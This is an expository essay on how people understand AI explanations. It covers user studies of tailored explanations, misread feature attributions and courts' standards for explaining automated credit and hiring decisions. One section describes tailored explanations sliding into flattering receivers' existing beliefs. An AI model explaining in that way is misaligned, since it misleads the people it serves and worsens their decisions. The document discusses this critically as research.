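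Tailoring an explanation to someone's interests can draw their attention away from the main findings, even when those interests are guessed correctly. Chan and colleagues examined the five readers whose scores fell by more than one point with the personalised summaries. One had read about programmes to improve children's diet and exercise in childcare. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, although the research had found little or no effect, and the reader then chose answers opposite to the findings. Another asked only what terms meant and later missed questions about the results. These five had scored very well on the expert summaries, so some of the decline may be due to chance.

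Chan and colleagues also used a language model to check the claims that GPT-5.2 added to explain the research. Medical abstracts supported 64% of the added claims in general summaries, but only about 50% in summaries written from a description of the reader. The checker compared each claim with only five extracts, so some unsupported claims may have been true. Support was much higher for claims about the research itself, at 98% in general summaries and 92% to 95% in tailored ones.

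### Guessing from the receiver's group

An explainer who doesn't know a person may use their age, sex or education to guess which explanation would suit them. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) questions whether such characteristics are a sound basis for tailoring. Chan and colleagues likewise found that education, health literacy, familiarity with the topic, age and sex did not predict who gained from personalised summaries, though their study of 50 people could easily have missed a small effect.

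A person's ability at the task may be more informative than their age or education. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) cites an experiment with a decision game in which explanations of an AI's suggestions helped only the players who were not very good at it. To find out whether Nora knows how its scoring works, a company can ask her, since it can't tell from her age or degree.

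Group-based guesses can also introduce stereotypes. Chan and colleagues had several models write summaries from information about the reader, presented either as a list or as a first-person life story. When given life stories, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, introduced or strengthened biased descriptions of protected groups in 6.5% of summaries, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did so in none.

A tailored letter can disadvantage a group without containing anything offensive. Suppose a company sends applicants who left school early a shorter letter that omits how their score was calculated. They may find the letter easy to read, but they will have less information to help them find an error in the calculation.

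### Different reasons for the same decision

Spillner and colleagues accept that their method could give two people different explanations of the same decision. They think this can help at home, but warn that in areas such as medicine and law, explanations may need to be the same for everyone or fully represent the system's reasoning.

Suppose Maya has the same record as Nora and the company rejects both. Nora thinks the system scored her competence, so her letter says that it forecasts how long people stay. Maya already knows this from a friend at the company, so her letter says that staff usually stay for ten years. Both letters are true and might be what each woman needs. But if they compare them, they may conclude that the company judged them by different standards. A lawyer who collected hundreds of such letters to look for discrimination would have a similar problem, because the letters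 would differ partly according to what each applicant already believed.

The company could avoid this by giving everyone the same facts and changing only the order or wording. Munduku's results suggest that order alone can have a large effect, at least for recommendations. But readers of a rejection letter may assume that the first reason is the most important. Nora and Maya could then read the same sentences in different orders and disagree about why the company rejected them. To prevent this, the letter would have to state how much each reason mattered.

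### Explanations that flatter the receiver

Tailoring an explanation to what people believe can turn into telling them what they want to hear, even if no one intends to deceive them. Suppose a company tries several versions of its letter and keeps whichever one each kind of applicant rates highest. Because applicants may give higher ratings to letters that agree with them, the company could end up sending the false letter about experience to those who think experience matters most. Even if it allowed only true reasons, it could still learn to leave out the penalty for being a woman.

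None of these experiments measured how far tailored explanations flattered people's existing views, so we don't know how large this danger is. However, Munduku cites experiments by Tintarev and Masthoff in which personalised explanations of recommendations increased people's satisfaction but made their decisions less effective. Spillner and colleagues' selection rule should work against flattery, because it picks the fact or rule that the person seems least likely to know or accept.

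### Letting the receiver ask

Receivers can ask only about what occurs to them, but even a question based on a mistake can be useful. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, 77.5% of the questions went beyond what the chart could show, and these were the questions that let the chatbot correct people. If Nora asked how much her lack of experience had counted against her, such a chatbot could tell her that the system ignores experience and then show her what it does use.

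However, Xuan and colleagues required participants to ask at least ten questions in all, whereas an applicant whose rejection doesn't surprise her may ask none. So the company would still have to put the most commonly needed corrections in the letter itself.

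## Interviews, field studies and surveys of receivers

A company has to know what applicants commonly get wrong before it can decide which corrections belong in every letter. Interviews and observation are good ways to find out, because people bring up assumptions that no experimenter thought to test. But interviewers rarely know how the same people would have responded to a different explanation, so these methods are poor for choosing between two letters.

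### What people ask about a system that might score them

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let the receivers ask the questions. They interviewed 24 people in German, all with little or no experience of AI. Twelve, mostly jobseekers or the personnel counsellors who advise them, discussed an algorithm that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work. The other twelve, mostly retired people, discussed a wristband that raises an alarm when an elderly wearer falls. Participants imagined voting on whether to adopt the system, and had half an hour to question a researcher about it. For the second fifteen minutes, they also had a list of questions collected from AI developers and designers.

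Participants asked most of their questions about training data, and many about the system's workings, only after seeing the list. They needed less prompting to ask about the system's purpose and use. They asked 18 questions about why anyone would introduce it, and 28 about how it would fit into existing organisations, including how someone could correct a mistake. One counsellor wanted to be sure that counsellors could still talk with jobseekers, because some people open up only after several conversations. The table of results sorts the questions about context and use into 13 types, none of which was on the developers' list.

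Participants asked nearly 400 questions, and only six were about how the system would handle a particular case, which is what feature attributions and counterfactuals explain. But none of the participants had received a score, and a jobseeker with a low score would probably ask about that first. Participants also asked 28 questions about the employment algorithm's inputs, such as how much weight an input had and why the designers had included it. A feature attribution addresses the weight but not why the input was included.

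Schmude and colleagues report that people who saw high risks in a system asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. The groups considered different products, which may explain much of this difference. The group that considered a wristband saw little risk, and their questions included whether they could shower with it on.

The answers often did not make people feel better informed. At the start, only four of the 24 said they did not understand the system well. After the questions, four felt they understood it better and six felt they understood it less. One jobseeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," and that realization may well have been progress. A retired participant's confidence came partly from watching television programmes about AI at night. The researchers did not test what anyone had learned, so we can't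 tell whose self-assessment was right.

Some participants felt that something was missing but could not say what. Others asked how the researcher would vote, or doubted that their own view would matter. The developers' list gave participants new topics to consider, but it also relied on knowledge they lacked. One jobseeker thought the data a system was "trained" on was simply its input. Someone who believes this could read a sentence about errors in the training data as being about errors in their own file.

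### What "regional labour market" meant

The employment algorithm was a real system that a private company developed for Austria's public employment service from 2015. It used records of past jobseekers to predict a new jobseeker's short-term and long-term chances of finding work from facts such as age, education and nationality. Counsellors were to use the scores when deciding what support to offer, and could overrule the system if they gave a reason. The project stopped in 2021 after objections about privacy, before the system went live, so the participants were reacting to a design that had not yet been used to make real decisions.

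The designers called one input "regional labour market". A 53-year-old counsellor asked Schmude and colleagues whether this meant the number of vacancies. One of the researchers replied that the designers had divided the city into types of labour market to reflect how many jobs were available, but that the input also stood in for where a person lived. The counsellor found this "quite discriminatory" and voted against the system.

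If the employment service had written to a jobseeker, "The regional labour market lowered your score," the sentence could have been true, but the jobseeker would probably have taken it as news about the economy. They would have had no reason from the letter to ask whether their address had counted against them. The counsellor's guess was partly right, which makes this kind of misreading hard to notice.

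The correction helped the counsellor understand the input better but made the system less acceptable to them. An organisation that judged its explanations by how readily people accepted them would therefore have a reason to keep the vague label.

Other participants drew different conclusions from what they learned. One counsellor came to think the algorithm could save public money and voted for it. Another came to see it as slightly less risky but voted against it, because it did not consider whether a person could stay in their old line of work or needed a new career. Five of the eleven people who voted on the algorithm supported it, compared with eleven of the twelve who voted on the wristband. The researcher had prepared the same information for everyone, but participants heard only the answers to their own questions. They may have disagreed partly because they had learned different things,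 not only because they had different values.

### When people disagree with the AI

People who use AI to help make a decision often have their own answer to compare with the system's. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) asked 32 people in Greater Vancouver, none with technical training in AI, what they would want to know in such cases. Participants considered up to four situations: selling a house, checking their risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car and studying birds for an exam. For each, the researchers described several reasons for wanting an explanation, including a conflict between the AI's output and the person's own judgement. Participants first said what they would want, then chose and ranked paper cards showing twelve kinds of information, such as feature attributions, similar cases and decision rules.

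As in Riveiro and Thill's studies, some participants saw no need for an explanation when the AI's answer matched their own. When the answers differed, they wanted to find out who was wrong. One wanted to see similar houses and reconsider their own estimate. Another, studying birds, would have looked for their own answer among the similar examples to judge whether the AI was completely unreliable or just needed some improvement. Participants also wanted to check whether the AI had the right input. One said that if the AI was very certain, they would want to know why their own estimate was wrong.

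The reasons for an AI's answer may not be enough to resolve a disagreement about it. Suppose a homeowner who has just replaced the kitchen disputes a model's estimate of the house's price, and the model has no information about kitchens. A faithful attribution would divide the estimated price among size, age and location. A list of the model's inputs would be more useful, because the homeowner could see at once that the kitchen was missing.

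Jin and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual could use the person's own answer as the contrast, for example by explaining why the AI estimated $650,000 and not $700,000. This is a sensible way to find out which contrast someone has in mind, but in Riveiro and Thill's experiment, counterfactuals that mentioned the output people expected did not fully satisfy them.

The interviews also revealed misreadings. According to Jin and colleagues, every participant intuitively understood feature attribution, and participants chose the feature attribution cards 143 times out of a possible 248. Yet some took the attributions as advice. One participant saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in a diabetes prediction, and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym every day. The chart showed what had influenced the prediction, not what would most improve the person's health.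 Exercise can also affect weight, so the two inputs were not separate choices.

Other participants mistook decision rules for instructions that people had given to the AI. Some thought the features highlighted in a counterfactual were the most important ones, when they were the ones that would have to change. One participant said that a curve relating house size to price should be drawn with all other features almost the same as those of their own house. Such curves are often drawn by averaging over all the houses in the data instead. The participant would then have a different reference group in mind from the one used to draw the chart, even though the chart would look clear.

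The disagreements in this study were imaginary, and the researchers had filled the cards with placeholder content. Participants could say what they would look for, but nobody tested whether seeing similar houses would have led them to a better price.

### Data scientists and their charts

Training does not reliably prevent such mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed eleven people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. Each received census data from 1994, a model that predicted who had earned more than $50,000, and one of two widely used explanation tools. One calculated SHAP values, and the other used a model simple enough to chart the effect of each input separately.

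The researchers had planted six problems based on interviews with other data scientists. For instance, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the model's predictions spike at that age. Data scientists sometimes fill in missing values with an average.

Only four of the eleven participants questioned the spike. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

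The chart was faithful to the model, which did predict higher incomes at 38. The participant wrongly assumed that the data were sound and that the prediction therefore reflected something true about the world. Kaur and colleagues describe a mismatch between how people thought the tools worked and how the designers meant them to be used. The tools were supposed to help people find problems, but some participants treated a chart as evidence that there were none. Some also trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

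In a follow-up survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning, about half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they did not find the explanations less reasonable and were not detectably less willing to deploy it. One concluded from a rearranged chart that a college education, full-time work, marriage and being white indicated a high income, which "makes actual sense". Across all the groups, about two-thirds considered the model ready to deploy.

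Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the scores in the explanation of a single prediction represented. Another 55% did not understand the scores at all, and often took them for the model's predictions. The test was strict, and the 23% who only repeated the chart's label may have understood more than they wrote. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

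Suppose a data scientist at Nora's company thinks an attribution of −18 for her last job means the model expects her to leave after eighteen months. A recruiter might repeat this in a letter, and Nora couldn't detect the mistake. Even if her own assumptions were reasonable, the explanation would fail because the company's staff had misunderstood their software.

Explanation tools have changed since 2020, and many now let users compare individual cases or explore groups of errors. Even so, Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which both practitioners and lay users misused such tools and trusted them too much. Participants in a 2026 study by Xuan and colleagues likewise thought they saw answers in charts that did not contain them.

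### The same output, read with different training

People with different backgrounds can also misjudge the same explanation for different reasons. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 American students on an AI course with 83 American online workers who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and education. Both watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, chosen by the same algorithm, but commented on them differently. One gave reasons in everyday language, another only announced its moves, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the algorithm's estimates of how good each available action was.

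Participants ranked the robots and explained their rankings. Overall, both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons. The students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about twice those of the online workers. The online workers were similarly more favourable than the students to the robot that announced its moves.

The students found the numerical robot harder to understand than the announcing robot, yet considered it more intelligent. Many thought the numbers would help them find faults, although few had worked out what the numbers meant. They could not have learned from the numbers why the algorithm rated one action above another. Some of the online workers also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, but for a different reason. One judged the robot intelligent because its output was impossible to understand.

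The online workers valued the announcements because they could see that the robot did what it had announced. Ehsan and colleagues had included these announcements as a neutral comparison, not as explanations. The workers seem to have wanted reassurance that the robot behaved consistently, while the students wanted something they could use for repairs.

The popularity of the robot that gave reasons doesn't show that its explanations were faithful. The numbers came directly from the algorithm, whereas separate software generated the reasons to sound like a person thinking aloud. The study also can't isolate the effect of AI training, because students and paid online workers differ in other ways. Participants had to rank the robots without ties, which may have made weak preferences look stronger.

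Ehsan and colleagues also cite fieldwork in which business analysts and data scientists interpreted an AI system's accuracy score differently. The analysts took it as a measure of whether the system was good or bad overall, while the data scientists thought about the types of error behind it. The difference could matter a great deal to Nora. Suppose 1,000 people apply to her company, and 100 of them would leave early. The model rejects 60 of those 100, along with 60 people who would have stayed. It has made 100 mistakes:

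40 early leavers accepted + 60 stayers rejected = 100

The model is therefore 90% accurate, but half of the 120 people it rejected would have stayed. A manager who treats 90% as a measure of overall quality might quote it in a rejection letter to reassure applicants. Nora could easily conclude that the model had a 90% chance of being right about her, but for rejected applicants the chance is 50%.

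### How far the findings travel

Evidence from one counsellor can show that someone can misread "regional labour market", but it can't be used to estimate how many jobseekers would. Schmude and colleagues recruited from a single region, and Jin and colleagues recruited volunteers through posters and online notices in and around one city. People who volunteer to discuss AI for an hour may be more curious about it than the average person who receives a rejection letter.

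Similar problems occur in other kinds of work. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on fields where failures can kill or seriously injure people, such as healthcare and aviation. It identifies seven groups of factors that influence how people interact with AI, one of which includes mismatches between users' expectations and their experience. But researchers in these fields most often measured users' perceptions, trust and attitudes, which can show that a system surprised a doctor but not whether the surprise led to a worse diagnosis.

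Much less is known about people outside the West. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) examined over 200 user studies to check whether researchers had considered cultural differences, recruited varied samples and avoided generalising to populations they had not tested. It reports a significant bias towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations. Most of the more than 30 literature reviews it examined mentioned neither relevant cultural differences in what people need from explanations nor the problem of narrow samples.

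*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* argues, based on psychological studies of the explanations that people in different cultures need and prefer, that popular explanation methods probably suit people from individualist cultures better than people from collectivist ones. These studies are a good reason to expect cultural differences in how people respond to AI explanations, but they don't establish how large the differences are. To measure them, researchers would have to give people in several cultures the same explanation of the same decision and test what each group concluded from it. Comparing satisfaction ratings would not be enough, since people in different cultures may use a rating scale differently.

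Some of the assumptions in Nora's case, such as how long people usually stay in a job, could easily vary between countries. Applicants who distrust large employers may care mainly about what a company hoped to achieve with its scoring system, while those who trust them may not ask. If an international company interviewed applicants in only one country, the resulting letter could omit the correction that applicants elsewhere needed most, even if it was translated perfectly.

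## What laws and courts require an explanation to achieve

Legislators and judges decide what explanation a company owes applicants without ever meeting them. Their laws and rulings are good evidence of what institutions count as a successful explanation, and of whether they expect the individual applicant, an average person or an expert to understand it. These texts don't establish whether people understand the letters companies send as a result.

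### A refusal over ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the most detailed European answer on what an explanation must achieve in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet Austria told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" and argued that any further detail was a trade secret.

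In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, but the city refused. It thought the company had already told her enough, although the company had added nothing since the court's decision.

The information the company gave CK did not fit the refusal. According to the Vienna court that later took up the case, it showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

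"Equal weighting" would have told her little even if it had been accurate. Suppose a company scores people from 0 to 100 on age, sex and address, averages the three, and requires 75. A woman who gets 90, 90 and 15 has an average of 65. The three factors have equal weight, but her address is the only one on which she scored below 75. Had it earned 45 points, she would have passed:

(90 + 90 + 45) / 3 = 75

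The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The Court noted that "meaningful" has different senses in the law's different language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest useful information, the Romanian relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish important information. The English and German words can mean either intelligible or of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so information that is easy to read but useless would not be enough.

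It concluded that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. If CK's actual assessment differed from the one she was told about, the company must also explain the difference.

The words "actually applied" limit how far a company can simplify. A simplification such as the three-year rule may not be enough, because it predicts a model's results without describing how the model reaches them. The judgment doesn't specify how much inaccuracy a company may accept to keep an explanation short.

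### Why a formula is not enough

The Vienna court had appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the company would also have had to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Someone with the right training could then recalculate her score and see whether the company had told the truth.

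The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must explain an automated decision to the person affected in a concise and intelligible way. Merely handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not meet this duty. The company must explain the process even if it is complex. The English text of the judgment says that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must be able to understand how the company used that data, which fits better with a right to learn the procedure.

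The Court suggested that one way to do this is to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the invented example, the company could tell the woman that she would have passed if her address had been worth 45 points and her age and sex had stayed the same.

However, the Court did not say which data the company should vary. The choice matters because the main purpose of the right is to let people challenge the decision. As Huang and Grote argued, a counterfactual that helps someone reapply may not help them contest the decision. If Dun & Bradstreet varied only CK's payment habits, she would not learn whether her sex or address had counted against her. A company that wanted to avoid a challenge would have good reason to vary only those habits.

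The expert's fuller list can still be useful if a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The company must then give the protected information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. This resembles Kasirzadeh's proposal to prepare a full account and shorten it for particular receivers. But the judgment provides for this step only when a company claims confidentiality. If Nora's company made no such claim and sent her a short, plausible letter, officials might never compare the letter with the model.

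The Court required an explanation that CK could understand, so that she could give her own view and contest the decision. She did not have to accept the reasons, so an explanation that persuaded her to sue could still be a complete success.

### Who gets an explanation at all

Later cases have applied the same standard to other credit agencies. PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in August 2025 that the agency KSV1870 must explain the scoring procedures it actually applied. In Germany, the Bayreuth regional court held that a person can demand a comprehensible account of which data affected the result, how, and with what weight (LG Bayreuth, 2025).

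The Bayreuth court also described a credit score as a statement of fact, not an opinion, because a scientifically established procedure assigns the person to a group predicted to behave in the same way. On this description, a score concerns a group as well as the applicant. An applicant who reads "20%" as a judgement of her own character has missed the role of the group, and a list of inputs and weights might not correct her misunderstanding.

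Much of the litigation has been about whether people are entitled to an explanation at all. A credit agency usually calculates a credit score, but a bank or phone company decides what to do with it. Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH (2026), held in June that the right applies only to automated decisions, but that a score can count as one if it plays a decisive role in someone else's decision. The German appeal court OLG Bamberg took a narrower view in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), an order about whether a person could stop an agency from scoring them automatically. The court said that producing or passing on a score is not enough if a third party then decides for itself.

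Nora could lose her right to an explanation if a recruiter looked at her score and genuinely decided for himself, because the decision would then not be fully automated. She would understand it no better than if the software had rejected her directly.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with the question in October 2026, in four claims against SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that SCHUFA had sent one claimant a table of every score it had passed to its customers in the previous twelve months. Each score came with a rating level, a probability that he would meet his obligations, and risk ratings for types of data such as past payment problems and length of credit history. For enquiries from the same bank, the probability ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation in the letter.

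This was a great deal of information about him, but he could not tell from it whether SCHUFA had made a mistake, his record had changed, or the agency had calculated the scores in different ways. Each possibility would have called for a different response.

*Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (n-tv, 2026) reports that the four cases must go back to Dresden for a new hearing, so SCHUFA does not yet have a final order on what it must write. Lawyers disagree about whom the ruling helps. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, says it brings clarity but raises the hurdles for consumers, while Pfitzer says it makes their case much easier to prove. Both could be right if claimants must connect a score with a particular refusal but can do so by showing that one soon followed the other. Pfitzer reports that the court accepted this kind of evidence and required explanations that people can understand.

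### Other duties to explain

The GDPR is one of several laws under which a person can learn the reasons for such a decision.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person must learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Seriously harmful decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
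| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit, whether or not a computer made them | The specific principal reasons |
| California's rules on automated decision technology | Important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, in which technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement | Enough about the logic to understand how the technology processed their data to produce an output |

Article 86 could help Nora where the GDPR does not, because it also covers decisions in which a human uses the system's output. It applies if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her own view therefore helps determine whether she has a right to an explanation, but not the standard the explanation must meet. It must be "clear and meaningful", and the article does not specify to whom it must be clear.

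Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, this right was to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone until December 2027 the rules that classify such systems as high-risk. The right depends on that classification, so people may have to wait until then to rely on it. California's regulations, approved in September 2025, give businesses that already use such technology until 1 January 2027 to comply.

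Regulation B's notice rules, which survived the April 2026 overhaul, are the most concrete of the four and the least tied to what the reader understands. A lender cannot state only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, or tick the closest reason on a sample form if it did not actually use that reason. These rules require the notice to be faithful to the lender's decision. But a notice that leaves out the comparison behind its reasons can be lawful even if the applicant is likely to misread it.

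If the same rules applied to jobs, "length of previous employment" might be enough for Nora's letter. It would probably not meet the European standard, because she could not learn from it that the company had used her last job to forecast how long she would stay. She could understand the phrase and still think the company had scored her competence.

### What legal experts made of four explanations

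Lawyers often have to decide whether an explanation meets a legal standard. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on the GDPR and automated decisions to judge explanations that existing software can produce. They contacted about thirty people and received nine usable questionnaires, then held six interviews of about half an hour each.

In the questionnaire, participants played the in-house legal adviser of a bank that had refused a customer credit. The refusals came from a real model, trained on German credit records and right about 81.5% of the time. Everyone saw a chart of which inputs mattered most across all customers. They also saw two of three explanations of the individual case: a feature attribution, a pair of counterfactual examples, or one rule for the refusal and another for acceptance. Each participant judged these for two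 customers the model had classed as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly.

State and colleagues could not say that any of the four methods complied with the GDPR. Participants considered the chart covering all customers the least useful, because it contained no information about the person who had been refused. One participant also suspected that it would mislead customers into thinking that moving money from a savings account to a current account could improve their chances.

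Participants disagreed about the counterfactuals. One thought they seemed "great to make a customer happy", since the customer would learn what to improve before reapplying, but found them no help in assessing the risk of discrimination. A small majority of the six people who saw counterfactuals thought they would help a customer contest the decision. The group also thought counterfactuals were inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. This casts some doubt on the Court's suggestion that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. It also supports Huang and Grote's argument, though only with the opinions of six people.

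Participants wanted much the same information whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer. "It's a matter of model, not the result," one wrote. This is sensible, because a customer who has just been refused can't know whether the model was right about her.

Some of the experts did not think that understanding was essential. One wrote that customers could contest a decision "even if they do not understand the explanation", because they would know where to inquire further. Another, in an interview, mainly wanted an efficient procedure, however hard the rules were to understand. The Court of Justice took the opposite view, that a right to contest a decision does not fully protect people who cannot understand the reasons for it. The experts' view is reasonable where a person can get help. CK had a lawyer, who could have used an explanation even if it meant little to CK. But most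 people who are refused a €10 phone contract will not hire a lawyer, and they have to decide whether to complain based on what they understand themselves.

### An average reader or this one

The interviews also show how hard it is to say who the reader is. One expert said that an explanation "depends on who is the recipient". Another distinguished two benchmarks, the average person and the average lawyer. A third doubted that an average user exists. Participants thought that the right explanation depended on the sector, the applicable law, how much the decision mattered to the person affected and what that person could do about it.

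In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities advised that information is intelligible if "an average member of the intended audience" would understand it. This standard is practical for a company that sends thousands of letters, but a letter can meet it even if many recipients don't understand it. If 600 out of 1,000 applicants understand a letter, the average applicant arguably does too, while the other 400 may draw the wrong conclusion.

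The standard is still demanding, because the average member of an audience may have a mistaken belief. If most applicants think that hiring software scores competence, a letter that doesn't correct this belief is not intelligible to the average applicant, however plain its language. To know whether its letter met the standard, a company would have to find out what its applicants believe. If Nora were the only applicant who believed this, the company could meet the standard without correcting her.

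A fully individual explanation would solve that problem but create the one Nora and Maya had when they received different reasons for the same decision. The GDPR partly avoids this by requiring information about the person's own data, so the letters contain different facts because the cases differ. It also requires companies to adapt their language for children. Participants in State and colleagues' study suggested translations and help for people with impairments. Like adapting language for children, these would change only how people receive the facts.

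One participant proposed layered explanations, with a short text for everyone and a link to more detail. The company could then give every applicant the same material and let each decide how much to read. This would work well for the man with the SCHUFA table, who knew he was puzzled. Nora isn't puzzled and would not click the link, so the correction she needs has to be in the short text.

### Testing whether people understand a notice

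State and colleagues asked experts, not customers, what the average customer would understand. Most of the experts were academics the researchers knew through their professional networks, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. They also told the experts to assume that the bank was truthful, which CK had good reason to doubt. The most convincing result is that the experts themselves had trouble. One said that the pictures were hard to follow "even [for] me, who has read a paper or two". Ordinary customers would probably find the pictures no easier, though they might manage well with a paragraph of plain text.

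Court rulings are no better as evidence of comprehension. Austrian authorities disagreed about whether CK had received enough information, which was possible because they were judging its adequacy rather than measuring what she had understood. The Court of Justice then set a standard for the explanation she should get. Langenbucher and Bauer ask whether the ruling enhances transparency. That depends on what companies write and what people conclude from it.

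The 2018 guidance suggests that companies unsure whether a text is intelligible could use reader panels or readability tests. Readability tests are easy to run, but they mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so even an ambiguous reason such as "length of employment" would score well.

A better test would be to give the letter to people like its recipients and ask what they conclude. For CK's letter, the questions might be which of her data the company used, which counted most against her, whether a different address would have changed the result, and whether her sex made any difference. "I can't tell from this letter" should be an option, because Xuan and colleagues found that people often read answers into explanations that don't contain them. The company would also have to compare the answers with what its model does, since readers can all draw the same wrong conclusion.

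Regulators have tested how well people understand other documents. Before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau replaced America's standard mortgage forms, it commissioned a study in which people answered questions about loans using either the old or the new forms. Those with the new forms did better. Mortgage forms are an easier case, because they mainly state the terms of a loan and most borrowers know what an interest rate is for. Someone reading a rejection letter may not know what the company was trying to predict, and a test limited to the words on the page would not detect this.
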